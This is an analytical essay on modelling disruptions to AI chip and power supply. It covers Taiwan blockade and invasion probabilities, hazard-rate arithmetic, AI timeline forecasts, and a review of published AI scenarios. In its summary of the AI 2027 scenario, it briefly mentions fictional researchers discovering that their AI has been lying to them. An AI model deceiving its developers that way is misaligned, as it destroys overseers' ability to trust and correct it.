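Taiwan stores enough gas for 12 days. If a third of deliveries stopped, the reserve would last 36 days, which would give the government time to redirect tankers. If all deliveries stopped, the reserve could be nearly useless, because it would run out in 12 days and there would be no tankers to redirect.

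Reserves also delay reliable evidence about a shock. Someone who judged the Hormuz closure by TSMC's April statement could have concluded that the supply problem was solved when the storage tanks were simply still full. South Korea said its helium reserves would last through June, so the third quarter was the first real test there. A writer choosing warning signs for a branch should look past the first few months of normal output and check whether replacement supplies are arriving.

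An input can be plentiful overall while the kind a buyer needs is unavailable. In 2021 chipmakers were producing huge numbers of chips, but carmakers couldn't get the ones they needed until production lines became free. A shortage of transformers could work the same way in the power branch. A rich developer can buy another developer's place in the queue, but only if the equipment suits its site.

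### Why a long Taiwan halt is different

The last row of this table uses the recovery curves for a halt that begins in 2028.

| Shock | What went missing | What buyers could do | Effect on chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 2026 | A fifth of the world's LNG and a third of its helium | Buy from other countries | No visible loss of AI chips |
| Car chips, 2021 | Capacity that chipmakers had given to other customers | Wait for a place on the lines | Carmakers went short, while fabs stayed busy |
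| Earthquake, 2024 | A few days of production and some unfinished wafers | Wait | Mostly made up within the quarter |
| Long Taiwan halt | At least 85% of the world's new AI compute | Compete for the rest | Years below the baseline |

Taiwan lost one of its own suppliers in the Hormuz crisis, but in a long halt, buyers elsewhere would lose Taiwan as a supplier. AI companies could still bid against phone makers for wafers, but most of the phone makers' wafers come from Taiwan too. With 15% or less of the normal supply left, AI companies would mostly be bidding against each other. Higher prices would determine which of them got the remaining chips but would add few to the total.

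The Hormuz closure is good evidence for Taiwan's claim that its chip industry copes well with disruption, and it should make writers more sceptical of scenarios in which the loss of one distant supplier stops the fabs. It is also relevant to a quarantine that delays ships but lets them through. It can't show how long the fabs would last if ships and planes stopped arriving, because they kept arriving throughout the closure.

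Panic orders could slow the recovery from a long halt. Companies that had lost their supply from TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would probably place duplicate orders with Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American fabs. All three would see enormous demand, but they would remember the glut after 2021 and know that much of this demand could vanish if Taiwan restarted. In a two-year halt, a replacement fab would open just as Taiwan's output was returning, so investors might reasonably refuse to pay for it. The permanent-loss curve therefore assumes that governments or large customers commit to buying the emergency fabs' chips even if Taiwan recovers.

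## Putting dates and probabilities on the branches

Power and chip shortages depend on whether construction has begun, so a writer can estimate their dates years ahead. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan depends on a political decision that could come in any year, so the writer can only give each year a probability.

### Dating a slow limit from lead times

A slow limit starts in the first year that new chips need more of an input than suppliers can provide. The table compares the power needed in the slowing baseline with three hypothetical supplies, in which utilities and on-site plants connect 35, 45 or 60 GW of AI data centres in 2026. Each supply then grows 20% a year.

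| Year | Power needed | Low supply | Middle supply | High supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 60 |
| 2027 | 53 | 42 | 54 | 72 |
| 2028 | 79 | 50 | 65 | 86 |
| 2029 | 98 | 60 | 78 | 104 |
| 2030 | 100 | 73 | 93 | 124 |

(Gigawatts of new power in each year.)

The shortage starts in 2027 with the low supply and in 2028 with the middle one. It never starts with the high supply, because growth in chip production slows before demand catches up. Nobody knows the true supply well enough to choose between these cases, so a range of start dates is easier to defend than a single year.

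The shortage ends when new capacity opens, and that date is the order date plus the lead time. If developers order large gas plants in 2028, once the shortage is obvious, those plants will open around 2035 at current lead times. Gas engines ordered the same year could arrive in 2029 or 2030, so the shortage would ease in stages. A fab begun in January 2028 would reach mass production between 2031 and 2033 by Wei's rule of three to five years. By the same rule, any fab that can relieve a wafer shortage in 2028 broke ground by about 2025, so a writer can count the sites where construction had started by then.

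A slow limit, such as a memory shortage, needs one probability for the whole condition. Separate odds for each year would be misleading, because a shortage in December will almost certainly continue into January. Nobody seems to publish odds on these conditions, so the probabilities below are rough judgements.

| Branch | Start | Relief | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild chip shortage | January 2027 | 2029 | 50% | Memory makers have already sold most of their 2027 output |
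| Severe chip shortage | January 2027 | After 2030 | 15% | Growth in HBM shipments would have to fall by about half after 2027 |
| Mild power shortage | During 2028 | After 2030 | 35% | Existing delays only have to get somewhat worse |
| Severe power shortage | January 2028 | About 2033, from large plants ordered in 2026 | 10% | Chip production has to grow fast while power supply stagnates |

### Dating a sudden halt from a hazard rate

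For a sudden event, the writer chooses a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If the rate stays constant,

chance within n years = 1 − (1 − hazard rate)ⁿ

At 5% a year, the chance that the event happens is 23% within five years and 40% within ten, and it passes 50% only in the fourteenth year. Year 1 is always the most likely year for it to happen for the first time. The chance is 5% in year 1 but 4.1% in year 5, because the event may already have happened by then. A scenario with a halt in 2028 therefore represents one of many possible dates and isn't a prediction that the halt will come that year.

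### What the Taiwan forecasts measure

Published forecasts cover different questions, so their wording matters as much as their numbers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, apparently from early 2026, quotes odds from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Improve the News, a news aggregator, has collected other forecasts, including one from the real-money market Polymarket.

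*Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh, 2025) is based on a survey sent to 162 American specialists, 51 of whom replied. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) is a CSIS survey of 79 former officials and China experts.

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave the official American view in its annual threat assessment, released in March. A more recent Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), relies on three current or former US officials and one other person.

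| Date | Source | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Kavanagh | Will China invade in the next five years? | About 85% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely"; nobody answered "very likely" |
| December 2025 | Lin and colleagues | Is the risk of a US-China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years higher than it was a year ago? | Higher: 41%; unchanged: 35%; lower: 24% |
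| December 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations, via Improve the News | Will there be a "cross-strait crisis" in 2026? | 50% or higher |
| Early 2026 | Manifold, via *Taiwan war timelines* | Will China invade by the end of 2027? Before 2030? | 22%; 37% |
| March 2026 | U.S. Intelligence Community | What do China's leaders intend? | They "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline |
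| April 2026 | Polymarket, via Improve the News | Will China invade by 30 June 2026? | 2% |
| October 2026 | The Straits Times | Will China invade before 2028? | US officials think it "increasingly unlikely" |

None of these figures is the chance that AI chips stop leaving Taiwan. The 41% in the CSIS survey is the share of experts who think the risk has risen, and even a rise from 1% to 2% would count. A "crisis" could be a large military exercise that delays no chip shipments.

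A forecasting question with precise rules can still be a poor guide to compute supply. Struct, a site that lists prediction markets, gives the rules of a Polymarket question on a military clash between China and Taiwan in 2026. An exchange of gunfire counts, but warning shots don't. The question would therefore resolve to "yes" after a brief gunfight that didn't affect compute, but to "no" if a blockade stopped every chip shipment without a shot being fired.

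There are far fewer estimates of the odds of a blockade or quarantine than of an invasion. The best evidence is a CSIS survey of experts from late 2023 by Lin, Hart and colleagues. The experts thought a quarantine was China's most likely choice if it wanted to coerce Taiwan in the next five years. If China wanted to force immediate unification, 80% thought a violent blockade by the armed forces was likely. Most doubted that a blockade alone would succeed, and a third of the Taiwanese experts worried that one would escalate to an invasion. These answers rank China's options for a given goal but don't give the chance that China pursues that goal.

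The published American assessment covers plans for an invasion in 2027 but gives no odds for a blockade or quarantine. The National Interest (2026) criticised it for hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis.

A writer therefore has to estimate separately how likely each action is and how likely it would be to stop the supply of AI chips. In this hypothetical example, a crisis that escalates counts once, under its most severe stage.

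| Action | Chance per year | Chance that it halts AI chips | Chance of a halt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 6% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Blockade | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Invasion | 2% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Total | 11% | | 5.0% |

Quarantines make up more than half of the Chinese actions but only an eighth of the halts. Using the 11% for the compute branch would more than double the estimated risk, and using only the 2% for invasion would leave out more than half of it.

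### Where "2027" comes from

The 2027 date became popular after a 2021 warning by Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top US commander in the Indo-Pacific. Commentators named the "Davidson window" after this warning, according to Fox News. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, reports that CIA director William Burns said in February 2023 that Xi Jinping had told China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. That year is the PLA's centenary. The Pentagon still believed in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by then, according to Army Times (2026). China has never publicly confirmed such an order.

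Armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments never start, so an order to be ready by 2027 doesn't imply a decision to attack. Most specialists understood the date this way. When CSIS surveyed experts in 2022, none of the former senior US officials considered 2027 a hard deadline for unification, and only 6% of the other experts did. The 2026 assessment is therefore consistent with Burns's statement, although it contradicts a common reading of it.

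China could also attack without being ready. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, points out that Mao sent light infantry into Korea in 1950, months after a civil war, and fought India in 1962, just after a catastrophic famine. In both cases he saw an immediate threat to China's security. Political events may therefore decide when an invasion starts, though readiness affects whether it would succeed.

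Several such events point to 2028 rather than 2027. The officials in the Reuters report think Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's next presidential election first. The last four were in January, so China would know the winner early in 2028. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions a separate Taiwanese identity, wins a fourth term in a row, the officials expect the danger to rise. One predicted that 2028 would become "pretty sporty". A scenario with a Taiwan branch in 2028 should therefore specify who wins. If the hazard rate for the year is 8% after one result and 2% after the other, and both are equally likely, the average is 5%, which is not the rate after either result.

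The officials also think Xi's anti-corruption purges have delayed the PLA's preparations. Xi and one other person are the only active members left on its seven-seat top commission. The analyst Amanda Hsiao, whom Improve the News quotes, concluded in March 2026 that China had effectively set aside an invasion for at least two years. But only 13% of experts in the CSIS survey thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force in the next two years, though they answered before the purges of early 2026. A quarantine would need far less preparation than a landing, so the delays reduce its probability much less.

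Some observers see little danger. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, points to the airports, railways and industrial parks that China is building in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and argues that a government expecting war soon wouldn't invest there. This is modest evidence about Beijing's plans, but it is little help in predicting how China would respond to a provocation. Others see more danger. The Washington Times (2026) accused US intelligence agencies of minimising the threat, and Kapper (2026), in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*, reports that some of Donald Trump's advisers feared a move within five years. Military leaders may have reasons to exaggerate the threat. Kavanagh notes that they need money and want their forces to prepare, and that one American general told his staff to expect war in 2025.

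### Converting cumulative odds to yearly ones

The Manifold odds are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how to do the conversion. A 22% chance by the end of 2027 covered about two years, so

yearly rate, 2026–27 = 1 − (1 − 0.22)^(1/2) ≈ 11.7%

For the next two years, the writer has to start from the 78% of cases in which no invasion has happened yet. In 63% of all cases, there is still none by 2030:

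yearly rate, 2028–29 = 1 − (0.63 / 0.78)^(1/2) ≈ 10.1%

Subtracting 22% from 37% and dividing by two gives 7.5% a year, which is too low because it includes cases in which the invasion has already happened. The two correct rates are close, so traders barely treated 2027 as special.

China didn't invade Taiwan in the first 11 months of 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the market was wrong. Suppose someone thought yearly invasion probabilities of 11.7% and 2% were equally likely to be right. After a full year without an invasion, their confidence in the higher figure would fall only from 50% to 47%.

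Polymarket's 2% is much lower than Manifold's 22% because it covered only 63 days. At the same rate, the chance over a whole year would be about 11%, very close to Manifold's. But prices this low are unreliable. A trader who bets against a 2% event can earn only about 2%, so few people bother to correct the price. If the true chance over those 63 days was 0.5%, the yearly rate would have been under 3%.

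Expert surveys point to lower rates. If "unlikely" in Kavanagh's survey means a 10–20% chance over five years, the yearly rate is 2–4%. *Taiwan war timelines* also suggests that Manifold's 22% might be a bit high and discloses the writer's own bet against it. In forecasts from 2013 to 2023, *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) found that many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, but forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low.

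For a halt in AI chips from any cause, a hazard rate of 2% in 2027 and 5% a year from 2028 fits this evidence reasonably well. It gives a 16% chance of a halt by the end of 2030. Rates between half and twice these would also be defensible.

### How soon forecasters expect advanced AI

A halt matters most if it comes before AI reaches the capabilities that a scenario is about. Forecasts of when that will happen have moved quickly in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change to the forecasts in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then shortened the group's forecasts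 sharply on 10 November.

The November update covers two milestones. The first is a **superhuman AI researcher**, which is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it to arrive in 2027. The second is a **top-expert-dominating AI**, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

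The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When they adjusted their model to match the speed-up, its median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028.

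Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical, partly because METR measured progress in AI research, while AI that masters every other field may also need data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that with even a sevenfold gain, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than its best AI models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a gain of only about 1.3 times.

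Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments may explain about as much of the speed-up as AI does. If so, a halt in chip supply would delay these milestones by more than the AI Futures Project's explanation implies.

### Which comes first?

If a conflict and an AI milestone each have a constant rate and don't affect each other, then

chance that conflict comes first = conflict rate / (conflict rate + milestone rate)

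Each day, each event has a small chance of happening, proportional to its rate, so the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With a conflict rate of 5% a year, conflict comes first 33% of the time if the milestone rate is 10% (5 / 15), and 9% of the time if it is 50% (5 / 55).

The formula needs continuous rates, which differ from yearly probabilities when the numbers are large:

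rate = −ln(1 − probability) / years

A 50% chance within one year corresponds to a rate of 69% per year, which lowers the second answer from 9% to 7%. The next table applies both formulas to the November forecasts for a top-expert-dominating AI. They cover the 1.14 years from 10 November 2026 to the end of 2027.

| Chance of the milestone before 2028 | Milestone rate per year | Conflict first, at 2% a year | At 5% a year | At 10% a year |
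|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 38% | 5% | 12% | 21% |
| 50% | 61% | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| 65% | 92% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Under the November forecasts, conflict is therefore unlikely to come before the milestone, even at a rate close to Manifold's. A lower conflict risk in 2027 makes this less likely still. If the risk is 2% in 2027 and 5% a year afterwards, and the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving each year, conflict comes first about 5% of the time.

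Disagreement about how soon AI will reach the milestone raises the estimated chance that a Taiwan halt comes first. Someone undecided between milestone rates of 10% and 50% should average the resulting chances, 33% and 9%, to get 21%. Averaging the rates first gives a rate of 30% and a chance of only 14%. A writer who finds Tadepalli about as convincing as the AI Futures Project should therefore take a Taiwan halt much more seriously than the November forecasts alone would justify. A halt after the milestone would still matter, because companies need chips to run the new systems.

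### Does progress in AI make war more or less likely?

The formula assumes that AI progress doesn't change the chance of war. There are three main views on this.

**War could start for reasons unrelated to AI.** *Taiwan war timelines* argues that China may act before either government takes advanced AI seriously. Xi is in his seventies and may want unification as his legacy, and Chinese leaders may fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken them later. Another forum post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, suggests that a long war with Iran could tie down American forces and give China an opportunity.

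Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the first post misrepresented his timelines. The post relied on AI forecasts for the 2030s, and its author accepts that the argument is weaker for anyone who is confident of very advanced AI before 2030. The November forecasts leave much less time for an unrelated war to come first. The Reuters report suggests that China drew a more cautious lesson from the wars in Iran and Ukraine, that an invasion has to succeed quickly. China's preparations for a quick invasion still seem incomplete.

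**An American lead in AI could provoke a war.** If Chinese leaders believed that advanced AI would give the United States a permanent advantage, they might see stopping Taiwan's chips as their last chance to prevent it. A complete halt from 2028 would leave the American lead in compute at about fourfold at the end of 2030, instead of thirtyfold. The intelligence assessment already states that China wants to counter what it sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan against its rise.

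But a fourfold lead is still large, and a halt would do little about the AI systems that American companies could run on the chips they already had. War is also a slow and dangerous way to catch up. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training methods for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

**Shared dependence on chips could deter a war.** The intelligence assessment warns of unprecedented economic costs to both countries from a long war, and Liu thinks such costs will keep Beijing from using force. In the Bloomberg Economics model, a blockade costs China a much larger share of GDP than it costs the United States.

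This protection may be weakening. Export controls have cut China off from most of TSMC's best AI chips, so it has fewer of them to lose. The assessment also expects China to speed up its efforts to become less dependent on foreign semiconductors and AI. TSMC's Arizona fabs will gradually reduce how much the United States would lose. Economic deterrence also depends on leaders caring more about growth than about sovereignty, and wars often start when leaders put sovereignty first.

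A writer can represent these views by changing the conflict rate. The rates here are illustrative.

| View | Conflict rate | Conflict first, milestone rate of 50% | Conflict first, milestone rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated causes | 5% | 9% | 33% |
| An American lead provokes war | 15% | 23% | 60% |
| Shared dependence deters war | 2% | 4% | 17% |

For now, the best default is to assume that AI progress and a Taiwan conflict have unrelated causes. The American assessment lists the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and possible US intervention as factors in China's decision, and the officials in the Reuters report add the coming elections. Neither source mentions AI progress as a factor. It could quickly become one if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 and Beijing knew about it. In that scenario, the writer should reconsider the conflict rate from that point on, because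 a rate based on the politics of 2026 would no longer be reliable.

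## How published scenarios handle these shocks

Published AI scenarios often mention Taiwan, but few include an event there that reduces the supply of chips. Usually, a government threatens the island and tension rises, but chip shipments continue. Even scenarios that include a shortage tend to leave out how much compute the world loses.

### Taiwan as a consequence of the AI race

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give China about 12% of the world's AI compute in early 2026, from smuggled chips, older foreign chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. Electricity isn't a problem for China in the scenario. China builds a data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant with enough power for the world's largest cluster, and sends over 80% of its new chips there. Because China is short of chips, some Communist Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan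 to remove the West's advantage.

In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2, the best model of the fictional American leader OpenBrain, in February 2027. The US president responds with cyberattacks on OpenBrain's rival DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Researchers later discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the scenario splits on whether OpenBrain keeps racing or goes back to a less capable model. The split has nothing to do with supply.

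The forecast behind the story makes it possible to estimate what a blockade would have done. Suppose all chip deliveries stopped at the end of February 2027. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 40 million to 100 million H100e that year, so it would have reached about 47 million by then. OpenBrain uses 18% of the world's compute from August to December, which would give it

47 million × 0.18 ≈ 8.5 million H100e

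instead of 14.4 million. This is 41% less, and about what Dean expected it to use in the spring. OpenBrain would still have Agent-3, which it develops in March. The research after that would suffer more, because Dean expected experiments to take 35% of the company's compute by the end of the year. A blockade in February would therefore slow the story's second half without preventing it.

An invasion of Taiwan could also change whether OpenBrain slows down at the branch point in *AI 2027*. The forum simulation *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reruns the scenario with an invasion included. If China invades in March 2026 and also steals Agent-2, the American lead shrinks to three months. That figure is unreliable because the simulation leaves China's chip supply unchanged, but the size of the lead still matters because OpenBrain can slow down without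 falling behind only if it is ahead.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a scenario in which war comes much later. China blockades Taiwan in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. Since the blockade depends on the AI race, it would presumably have come earlier if the race had reached that stage five years sooner.

The date of a war can reasonably depend on a scenario's plot. If an American lead in AI provokes the war, its date should depend on progress in AI, and the writer has to specify which capability provokes China and how Beijing finds out about it. Stratechery points out that missiles could destroy TSMC's fabs without an invasion, and recommends letting Huawei and other Chinese companies buy from TSMC so that China stays dependent on it. By that reasoning, a scenario in which Washington loosens controls on those purchases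 should have a lower risk of war.

### Limits set by machines and governments

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) has the best-supported physical limit. It is a five-year story that its authors call disciplined imagination and "not a prediction". In its compute forecast, a shortage of EUV machines slows growth from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031. The forecast extends a slowdown that has already begun and uses a count of machines only to check that its total is physically possible, so the timing rests partly on evidence and partly on judgement. The forecast includes no production halt in Taiwan.

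Europe 2031 also forecasts where the chips will go. Europe's AI data centres grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. Europe's share of the world total rises to 8% in 2028, then falls back to just over 5%. In 2031 China has about 15% and the United States a little under 70%. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* puts the gap between Europe and the United States at 16 GW when the story begins and over 200 GW when it ends.

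The European figure assumes that developers complete most of the projects they have announced. Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of new data-centre capacity to come online as planned. If that applied to the 19 GW Europe still has to build, it would have 11.5–13.4 GW in 2031, or 3–4% of the world total. A European power shortage would hardly change world compute, because chipmakers are already producing almost as much as they can and would sell the same chips to other regions.

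The dates of the political events in *Europe 2031* are less plausible. According to AI World, the story has American restrictions on access to the best AI models beginning in 2029, but Washington temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. In the scenario, the US government also rations Europe's access to compute, according to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Rationing could hurt a European company as much as a halt in Taiwanese chip production, even though the global chip supply would not shrink.

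Late in *Europe 2031*, Washington moves to seize ASML. Frederike calls the company Europe's one point of leverage in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*. A forum response to *Europe 2031* argues that Washington's move follows from the scenario's assumption of a race. In a race with a single ranking, it says, a middle power's other strengths count for little, so ASML becomes something to seize rather than bargain with.

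A seizure would reduce compute only if it interrupted the supply of machines, and even then only slowly. If chipmakers lost a year's deliveries, about 85 machines, they would have roughly 615 in 2031 instead of 700, or 12% fewer. The machines they already owned would keep working as long as ASML's engineers serviced them. Losing a year of TSMC's production would reduce compute far more.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommendation for delaying superintelligence, governments deliberately limit AI computing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect.

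The plan still depends on chip factories running at full speed. Americans receive a yearly payment tied to compute production, and the payment rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. According to Astral Codex Ten, the factories should be easy to control because they are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue when it is part of the central problem. The objection is convincing because Taiwan would have to let inspectors from China, which claims the island, into the factories that are Taiwan's main source of leverage.

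A halt in production would also make hidden chips more important. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the slowing baseline's stock at the end of 2028, they would miss about 3.4 million H100e. After two years of normal production, the hidden chips' share of the total would fall to 0.5%. If production stopped, it would stay at 1.5%, leaving a country that secretly held those chips in a stronger position.

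Other sets of scenarios divide the future by policy or general trends. In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens controls on compute and democracies have a commanding lead, which Anthropic thinks could be 12–24 months. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) describes four futures for the United States, China and Taiwan that differ in trade decisions and technological leadership. The Centre for Future Generations divides its scenarios by the speed and concentration of AI progress. In the slowest, a shortage of training data holds AI back.

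These divisions help compare policies, but they can't show when a physical shock would happen or how large it would be. A writer could add the same halt in chip supply to each future and see which policies still work. Tighter export controls, for example, would achieve much less in a year with hardly any new chips to withhold.

### An invasion that stops the chips

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (2025) treats a Taiwan shock much more seriously. It keeps most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war in 2025 causes a depression, and by early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan. China invades Taiwan late that year, one or two years earlier than planned, and the United States stays out. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep it from China.

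The United States and China then race to build the world's largest chip foundry, which takes more than four years. The American president limits how much of the chip supply OpenBrain can use, while China pools its chips for AI. This helps China build A1, a model somewhat better than its best human researcher. But A1 only triples the speed of research, and by the end of 2027 progress has become very slow everywhere. Electricity is not a factor in the scenario.

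The cause is clear, and four years is a reasonable time to build and equip a large fab. The size of the shock is much less convincing. The scenario sets a "hard upper limit" on compute for the next half-decade, as if nobody outside Taiwan could make advanced chips. TSMC also has many fabs, and engineers would have to sabotage most of them to cause a shock this large. The trade war had already cut off most of America's supply of Taiwanese chips, so the invasion itself removes relatively little. The scenario also doesn't separate the slowdown caused by the war from the slowdown caused by the depression.

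The author chose the war's date to suit the plot, since the war has to stop compute growth before the end of 2027 to prevent the outcome in *AI 2027*. They acknowledge this and present the story as proof that another path is possible, not as the most likely path. The story ends about a year into a shortage of more than four years, so it can't show who ultimately gains from it.

Hardly any of these scenarios give odds for what happens to Taiwan. An exception is Bayesian Investor's *An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* (2025), in which trade pressure leads to a negotiated takeover after six months. It gives a negotiated agreement without casualties a 25% chance and also considers a war in which the United States does little more than it has for Ukraine. The fabs would probably survive a peaceful takeover, so the effect on compute would depend on whether Washington and Beijing let American companies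 keep using them.

### The scenarios against the six requirements

| | *AI 2027* | *Europe 2031* | *AI 2040: Plan A* | *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | China considers a blockade or invasion; forces move around Taiwan | Too few EUV machines | The US and China jointly control chips | China invades; engineers destroy TSMC's factory |
| Start | Early 2026 and February 2027 | Already under way in 2026 | Late 2020s | Late 2026 |
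| Size | No chips lost | Growth falls from 2.2 to 1.25 times a year | Control of all new chips and 98.5% of old ones | Compute stops growing, but no figure for the loss |
| Duration | None | Through 2031 | Until about 2040 | Over four years |
| Who is hit | Nobody loses chips | Everyone; Europe's share stays near 5% | Developers in both countries | Both countries; China gains slightly |
| Probability | None for Taiwan | None | None, since it is a recommendation | Not the most likely path, but no figure |
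| Basis of the date | Plot | Part evidence, part judgement | Plot | Plot |

Only *Europe 2031* gives a usable figure for lost growth, and that figure is for a gradual limit. None of the four scenarios gives a probability, though this is the easiest gap to fill. Readers could tell from even a rough range whether the author considers the event likely or is only exploring what would follow.

### Should forecasts include wars unrelated to AI?

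*Taiwan war timelines* criticises AI forecasters for assuming that any war over Taiwan would be about AI. China has other reasons to act, and a war over Taiwan could delay AI by years. The post reports finding no mention of a possible conflict in the AI Futures Project's "all-things-considered" forecasts.

The main defence is that a model can reasonably leave out external shocks. Someone who studies how quickly AI can automate research may have nothing useful to add about Chinese politics. The post accepts this defence if forecasters clearly state the exclusion and, when the risk is significant, estimate its size. This seems right, and the standard is stricter for an all-things-considered forecast than for a model, because readers will take the forecast as a statement about what will actually happen.

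The omission matters more the further ahead a scenario runs. If the risk of a halt is 2% in 2027 and 5% a year afterwards, the chance of at least one halt is 2% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2031 and 50% by the end of 2040. *AI 2027* could therefore leave out an unrelated war with little effect on its forecast. *Europe 2031* needed at least a note about one, and a plan that runs to 2040 needs a full branch. The AI Futures Project could argue that a deal between Washington and Beijing would make war less likely. If the deal cut the risk to 1% a year from 2030, the chance of a halt by the end of 2040 would fall to 21%, which is still too high to ignore.

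A scenario written as a single story will usually leave out a war over Taiwan, even if its author takes the risk seriously. If the chance of war is 5% a year, peace is the most likely outcome each year, so an author who always writes the likeliest next event will never include a war. Yet the chance of a war within 14 years is more than 50%.

Including the risk may barely change the odds that an AI milestone arrives:

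overall chance = chance of no halt × chance without a halt + chance of a halt × chance with a halt

Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 without a halt and a 50% chance with one. If the chance of a halt is 20%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%. Leaving out the halt raises the forecast by only six percentage points. A halt could have a much larger effect on who has the most compute, or on how many copies of an AI system companies can run. There is therefore more reason to include the war in a scenario about the balance of power than in a forecast of when AI reaches a milestone.

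An author who leaves out a Taiwan disruption can state that assumption in one sentence, such as "This scenario assumes no halt in Taiwan's chip exports before 2032, which we think is about 80% likely."

### The 2026 invasion as a complete branch

The invasion in *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* can be used as a branch with a few changes. The changed version keeps the landing and the sabotage but removes the earlier trade war and depression, so that the lost compute has one cause. It also moves the invasion to July 2028, six months after Taiwan's next presidential election.

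| Requirement | Rewritten branch |
|---|---|
| Event | Chinese troops land on Taiwan's main island, and staff sabotage the EUV machines in its leading-edge fabs, which never restart |
| Start | 1 July 2028 |
| Size | 85% of the baseline flow in the second half of 2028, 80% in 2029 and 70% in 2030 |
| Duration | Beyond 2032; annual deliveries return to their level before the invasion around the end of 2031 |
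| Who is hit | All of TSMC's customers, mainly American companies; Huawei keeps its Chinese suppliers |
| Probability | About 0.5% for the second half of 2028 |

The probability is based on the illustrative 2% yearly rate for an invasion, which gives 1% over half a year. A 50% chance that the fabs don't survive reduces it to 0.5%. The chance of an invasion that destroys the fabs between 2028 and 2032 is about 5%, so July 2028 is only an example of when it could start.

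The next table uses the slowing baseline and the permanent-loss curve. The invasion comes six months later than in that curve, so the emergency fabs also open six months later, and supply from outside Taiwan reaches 35% of the baseline in 2031 and 45% in 2032.

| Year | Baseline: flow | Branch: flow | Baseline: stock at year's end | Branch: stock | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 117 | 67 | 224 | 174 | 22% |
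| 2029 | 187 | 37 | 411 | 212 | 48% |
| 2030 | 243 | 73 | 654 | 285 | 56% |
| 2031 | 316 | 111 | 970 | 395 | 59% |
| 2032 | 411 | 185 | 1,381 | 580 | 58% |

(Millions of H100e.)

This version has no hard upper limit. The stock grows by about a fifth in 2029 and a third in 2030, then more than doubles in the next two years. AI developers would face a painful shortage, but they could still train larger models, especially if they took compute from customers.

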